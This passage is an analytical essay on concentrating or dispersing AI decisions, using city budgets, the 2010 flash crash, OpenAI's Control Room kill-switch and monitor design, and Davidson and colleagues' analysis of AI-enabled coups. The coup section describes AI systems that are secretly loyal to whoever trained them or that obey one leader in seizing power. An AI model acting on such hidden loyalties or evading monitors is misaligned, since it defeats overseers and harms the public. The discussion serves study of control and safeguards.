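A central authority without competitors could keep its reviewers without losing out to a faster rival. A city's finance department, for example, could take three days to check a budget without losing residents to a neighbouring city. But a single official could also abolish the review for everyone, and governments that compete with each other over trade or defence face much the same pressure as firms to cut review.

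In the second city, the change could be almost invisible. In the parks example, advisers that recommended 14 percent moved the average from 10 percent to 12. If the advisers can also submit budgets themselves, and 80 percent of residents let them do so without looking, the average rises to 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 12 = 13.6 percent. Steering grows from 2 percentage points to 3.6, or from $20 million to $36 million, although the advice is the same and every resident can still overrule it.

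### How far the shift has gone

Businesses already let language models do more than advise. Keppo and colleagues cite Delta Air Lines, which uses generative AI to determine some of its domestic fares, and Fish and colleagues cite Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest online market for second-hand goods. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial templates for sales agents that prepare a price change and leave a person to approve it. This keeps a human check, but a weak one if a manager approves 300 changes in a morning.

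Consumer assistants moved the same way in 2026. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the agents can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). This figure shows how quickly people can adopt an agent, but it does not measure how much control they have given up, because someone can set one up without trusting it with important decisions.

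The best data on how people approve AI agents' actions come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users in more than two-fifths. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had partly switched from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, which may be a better use of their attention. But programmers can often test the result and restore an earlier version, while someone whose agent has sent an email or bought a plane ticket has fewer ways to recover.

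### Who sets the pace and whom the agent serves

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative and will probably keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects depends more on how people and organizations change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

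This weakens the prediction that competition will quickly remove people from every decision. Licensing, liability and professional rules can make it unprofitable to drop a human reviewer. In the example above, a law that made the firm compensate outsiders for its errors would make the review worth 1,250 euros a day to the firm, more than its cost, so the firm would keep the reviewer. Slow adoption also gives legislators time to pass such a law.

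Even if institutions have time to respond, they may not use it. Gradual disempowerment is by definition slow, and it works partly by weakening the institutions that Kapoor and colleagues rely on. Researchers could test the two views against each other by tracking whether human review survives in industries where errors mostly harm outsiders, and whether rules requiring it become stricter or looser as those industries automate.

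A second proposal is to build AI agents that their users control, which Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar call agent advocates in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). They warn that if the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce also control people's agents, those companies will be able to watch users more closely and make it harder for them to leave. Agent advocates would need public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms do not own, common standards for safety and for connecting services, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competing agents.

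An adviser's owner can dominate a user even if the adviser only makes suggestions. A user who controls an agent of this kind could guard against this by inspecting its instructions, changing its model or moving it to another supplier. Residents of the second city could also use their agents to have one company's model check another's recommendations, which would give them a real choice among critics.

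But loyalty to the user does not remove the pressure to delegate. A firm with a perfectly loyal agent still saves 750 euros a day by dismissing its reviewer. Two loyal pricing agents can also keep prices high for their owners at the expense of customers, whose own agents could do little except report that all the sellers' prices were high.

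## Stopping and reversing failures with and without a centre

Suppose ten AI systems each have a 5 percent chance of failing badly in a given year, and their failures are independent. If any one failure would cause a disaster, the risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single system of the same quality. If a disaster happens only when at least six of the ten fail, the risk is about 3 in a million.

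Shared causes change the chance that at least six systems fail far more than the chance that at least one does. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a fault that strikes all ten at once, they all fail together 0.5 percent of the time. This raises the chance that at least six fail to about 0.5 percent, some 1,800 times higher than if failures were independent, but still a tenth of the risk from a single system. The chance that at least one fails drops slightly, to 37 percent, because more of the failures coincide.

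Dispersal therefore raises the risk of harms that one system can cause alone, such as helping someone to make a pathogen. Ten systems would be as safe as one here only if each failed a tenth as often, or about 0.5 percent of the time. Dispersal lowers the risk of harms that require many systems to fail together, such as badly distorting the average of ten thousand budgets.

Many harms add up, and dispersing decisions changes the pattern of these losses but not their average. If one adviser plans the drainage for all ten districts of a city, the city loses its whole drainage budget about one year in twenty. With a separate adviser for each district, it loses a tenth of the budget in 32 percent of years and more than that in 9 percent. The average loss is 5 percent either way, but when only one district fails, the other nine can help repair it.

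### When anyone can act

Having many parties who can each act alone is dangerous even when they all mean well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but has to estimate its value. One member's approval is enough for the step to go ahead, so the highest estimate decides. That estimate is usually further above the truth in a larger group, whereas the majority in Condorcet's jury becomes more reliable as the group grows.

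Let V be the true value of the step, N the number of members and F(x) the probability that a member's error is below x. If errors are independent, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step is

1 − F(−V)^N

When V is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly approves 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

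Among five people with the same errors, a majority vote cuts the chance of taking the harmful step from 58 percent to 3 percent. People who cannot communicate can instead require stronger evidence before acting. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, the best rule for four people is for each to act only when their own estimate of a step's value is above 1, rather than above 0. The chance that someone takes the harmful step then falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, and someone would still take a step worth +1 in 94 percent of cases. But if one of the four ignores the rule, the risk rises to 21 percent.

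Such restraint faces a serious historical objection. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such restraint might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes that concession central to its case for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that excessive deference to authority may have made such action too rare in the past. The historical record is also a poor guide to irreversible harms, because only people in a world that survived its past mistakes can consult it.

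The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member can block a step. If ten people each hold a veto, at least one of them will block a step worth +1 in 82 percent of cases. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council holds such a veto. A city whose districts could each veto an emergency repair would often leave a leaking pipe unrepaired.

### Noticing a failure

More observers notice more failures, but they also raise more false alarms. Ten independent monitors that each have an even chance of spotting a failure will miss one in a thousand. If each also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of days without a failure, and any alarm stops the system, it will stop needlessly on 40 percent of those days. Requiring two alarms cuts this to 9 percent and still catches 99 percent of failures. Requiring six alarms would catch only 38 percent.

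A sensible arrangement therefore requires more agreement to take an irreversible step than to stop one. A city might need six approvals out of ten before selling a park, but only two objections to delay the sale for a week. This works as long as delays do little harm and the monitors do not make the same errors.

Separate monitors, like small recommender systems, may also each have too little data to detect a shift that is happening everywhere. A central monitor can combine the data, but its staff may have reasons to ignore what they find, and outsiders who could challenge them may lack the data. Detecting a problem doesn't help if nobody has the power to act on it, as with the years of complaints about Croatian Wikipedia.

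### Five seconds in May 2010

On May 6, 2010, American financial markets suddenly fell and recovered in what became known as the flash crash. The event allows an unusual comparison between central and separate decisions to stop, because an exchange halted trading in one market while individual firms stopped on their own in others. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the investigation by two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

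Prices had already fallen that day because of worries about European debt, and fewer people than usual were offering to buy. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

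High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if this trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program would sell 1,800 contracts in the next minute instead of 900, even though no additional investor wanted them. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

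At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that traders could still submit orders during the pause. When trading resumed, more people were willing to buy, and prices steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program went on selling until about 2:51, so the market recovered without anyone switching off the program that had started the fall.

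CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with leading to the recovery. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the regulators also judged the pause effective. We cannot tell from a single event whether prices would have recovered anyway. After the pause, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed quickly, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

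Pausing separately had the opposite effect. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price movements, so that they could check whether their data were wrong or some catastrophe had happened. But when many firms withdrew at once, the remaining sellers had almost nobody to trade with. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Unlike the exchange's pause, which had stopped buyers and sellers together, each firm's pause removed only its own orders, so everyone else kept trading with fewer orders available.

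In Euromoney's *FX comment*, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, blames "disparate trading rules and conventions" across exchanges for aggravating the disruption. The US also had central circuit breakers that could halt all its share markets together, but they were designed for a different kind of emergency, and prices never fell far enough to trigger them.

### Stopping a model

A company that runs its AI models on its own computers can stop them much as an exchange stops trading. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for its models from training to public release. One is a central system that tracks research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

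凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the system stops a job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alert or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. OpenAI's public services use separate emergency procedures, so the 35 seconds do not show how fast the company could withdraw ChatGPT.

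The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or the monitoring software decides to stop the job. If a monitor takes two hours to notice a problem and a manager takes another hour to decide, the stop accounts for about 0.3 percent of the total delay. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus vite* that an earlier alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop.

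No comparable switch exists when ten thousand residents each run an adviser from a different supplier. The city could warn them that the advisers overrate parks. In the parks example, the advice had moved $20 million, so if the warning led 30 percent of residents to ignore the advice, $14 million would still be in the wrong place. But the city controls the treasury, so it could stop the payments while residents reconsidered, even with no power over the advisers.

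### What nobody can take back

Stopping a failure prevents further harm, but the harm already done may be permanent. After the markets closed on the day of the crash, the exchanges and the securities industry's self-regulatory body agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m., but a sale at 59 percent below the 2:40 price would have stood.

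The prospect of cancellations had also made the crash worse. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $4 during the panic and resold them at $9. If the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe 1,000 shares it did not have. Firms could not predict which trades would stand, and some said they weighed this risk, among others, when deciding whether to keep trading. A power to undo mistakes works better if people know in advance when it will be used, and the regulators later approved more objective rules for cancelling trades.

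How fully a company can withdraw an AI model depends on whether others hold copies of it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can replace a faulty version for every user. If it has published the model's weights, it can release a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. If 100,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99.9 percent of them delete their copies, 100 people still have the old version, and any of them can make more copies. This hardly matters if the fault is poor budget advice, because most people will prefer the corrected version, but one remaining copy may be enough to help someone make a pathogen if the model has that ability.

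Because published weights can't be withdrawn, they also protect users from the supplier. A city that runs them on its own machines can keep using its model even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its price or comes under pressure from a hostile government. If a central update goes wrong, the city can stay on the version it has. Publishing weights therefore makes it harder for anyone to dominate users by threatening to withdraw a model, but it also means that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one. Since nobody can reverse publication, the unilateralist's curse applies to it. If ten developers have models of similar ability, the one most optimistic about the risks decides for all ten whether such a model gets published.

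### The danger of a single switch

If all ten thousand residents use the same adviser, one faulty update can mislead them all, though trying each update in one district first reduces the risk. If 5 percent of updates contain a serious fault and trials catch four-fifths of these faulty updates, only 1 percent of updates will cause a failure across the city. But trials are less useful against faults that appear only when everyone uses the system at once or after years of reliance.

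The switch can also fail. OpenAI designed Control Room so that, if it fails, the jobs it controls stop producing output until it recovers. This is reasonable for research, where a day's delay costs money. If a hospital's diagnostic systems all stopped for the same reason, patients could die. An operator can instead let the systems continue when the switch fails, but then nobody can stop them during the failure. In either case, connecting ten separate systems to one switch exposes them to a common-cause failure they did not have before.

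People may also fight over who controls the switch. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have so far needed soldiers to carry them out and civil servants to keep the government running. If a coup needs 100 officials and each has an independent 95 percent chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the true chance would be higher, but any of them might still refuse. AI systems that did all their jobs and obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle.

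Davidson and colleagues identify two further routes to a coup. An AI system could be secretly loyal to whoever trained or altered it, and serve them while appearing to serve the state. Or a few officials could gain exclusive access to systems far better than people at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading others and attacking computers. They could then build up their power until they were ready to stage a coup. Nobody has observed a coup of either kind, so the argument rests on what such systems could do.

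To prevent a coup, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how the government uses the suppliers' AI. If one supplier's AI runs the army, another's the navy and a third's the police, and control of any one force is enough to seize the capital, a conspirator could succeed by corrupting the AI from any one of the three suppliers. If an order to deploy troops at home requires approval from all three suppliers' AI, the conspirator would have to corrupt all three.

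The same problem arises with the companies and governments that develop the most advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, note that a single project would be easier to protect against theft, because attackers would have fewer places to break into. It might also reduce racing between Western developers. But it would give great power to whoever ran it, and its effect on competition with China is hard to predict. In the full analysis, published by the research group Forethought, they tentatively guess that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate power, but call the overall balance very unclear. They also wrote the coup analysis with Finnveden, so the two judgements are not independent.

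### Goertzel's network that nobody can carry away

A decentralized AI system is vulnerable to theft because a network of thousands of machines gives a thief thousands of places to copy it from. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, worries that someone could copy part of Hyperon, his planned decentralized AI, and replace its beneficial goals with selfish or malicious ones. He considers this a weak point in his case for decentralization, but he thinks the dangers of central control are worse.

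Goertzel proposes making the most dangerous abilities depend on many machines working together. A reasoning system must repeatedly choose its next step from a vast number of possible ones. Hyperon would learn to choose well from experience in many fields, such as biology and finance, and Goertzel expects the combined skill to be much greater than anything it could learn in one field. He wants to divide this part of the system, which he calls inference control, among many machines so that none ever holds all of it.

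The basic technique is called secret sharing. To divide the number 42 among three machines, someone picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 61 and 93, and chooses a third, 88, so that the sum ends in 42. Each machine gets one number as its share. Any two shares reveal nothing about the secret, because every value of the third is equally likely. The machines can also calculate with secret numbers without reconstructing them. If they hold shares of a second secret, each can add its own two shares, and the totals are shares of the sum of the two secrets. With more elaborate versions of this method, the machines in Hyperon could work out the next step of reasoning and reveal only that step.

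In terms of the ten systems at the start of this section, Goertzel is trying to turn a harm that one failure can cause into one that requires many failures. Riskier tasks would need approval from a larger and more varied group of machines. A question that combined biology, chemistry and security might need approval from trusted machines in each field, along with independent checkers and human review, while an everyday question would need no special approval. Encrypted calculation is slow, so the network would use it only for this small control layer and do most of its reasoning without encryption.

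Goertzel acknowledges that the method would not stop an authorized group from using the network for harm. He also says that it depends on knowing that the members of a group really are separate, and that someone might imitate the hidden controller by learning from its answers. A young network would have little protection, because it would not yet have gained the experience that makes the whole better than its parts. He has only begun to work out the mathematics, and nobody has shown that a general intelligence would divide in this way.

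Even if the scheme worked, it would protect only Hyperon. A group that could not copy the network might get published weights from another developer. The machines could also share a fault if they all ran the same software.

### Separate decisions with shared stopping rules

In response to the crash, American regulators worked with the stock exchanges on a trial of a shared stopping rule. If a share's price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, every American market would pause trading in it for five minutes. Traders still decided for themselves what to buy and what a share was worth. Because the rule applied to every market at once, no exchange lost business to a rival by pausing.

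AI developers have a similar reason to want a common rule, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind. OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before taking AI past agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not define the limit or what a developer would have to do to pass.

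Those gaps matter because a developer that helps write the test can favour one it expects to pass. A more basic difference is that an exchange can stop trading because the trades happen on its own computers, whereas nobody controls all the computers on which people could train an AI. A developer outside the agreement could continue, and if its model were dangerous enough, the others' restraint would not help.

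Voluntary stops can work among people who know one another. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a way to overcome the unilateralist's curse without a central authority. But rival states and companies may have neither the months these scientists had to reach agreement nor their strong professional interest in each other's approval.

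Another mixed arrangement is a central project with limits on who controls it and for how long. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if there is a serious prospect of the first project to build artificial general intelligence leading to a world government, the project should belong to a coalition of democratic countries with fixed voting shares, under an explicitly temporary arrangement. With an end date, the project's leaders lose their powers unless they win approval again. However, the end date is of little use if the project has by then become too powerful for anyone to enforce it.

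The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied arrangements that fall between a single hierarchy and a collection of isolated local groups. In these arrangements, which she called polycentric, several authorities, some local and some covering larger areas, make their own decisions but overlap and can check one another. In her research on American policing, the right size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments often served neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, while services such as crime laboratories benefited from covering a wider area.

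Ostrom warned that small self-governing groups can become local tyrannies or face problems too large for them. She valued overlapping authorities partly because people could appeal from one to another. But overlapping authorities can also duplicate work, blame one another or leave a problem to somebody else. To handle an emergency that lasts minutes, they need to have agreed beforehand who can order a stop.

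For the city budget, such an arrangement could let residents choose their advisers and draw up their own budgets. The treasury would hold back money for any item that rose or fell by more than 10 percent from the previous year until the council had examined it. In the parks example, the rise from 10 to 12 percent of spending is a 20 percent increase, so the treasury would hold back the money. To limit the council's power, the rule could require the treasury to release the payment after thirty days unless the council published its reasons and a majority of residents voted to reconsider.

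A limit of this kind catches sudden failures much better than gradual ones. If advisers raised spending on parks by 9 percent a year, it would nearly double in eight years without triggering a review. The council might not notice, especially if its members used the same advisers. To detect slow changes, an independent auditor would need to compare the budgets with those of residents who had agreed from the start not to use an adviser, because eight years of advice may also change what the other residents would choose on their own.
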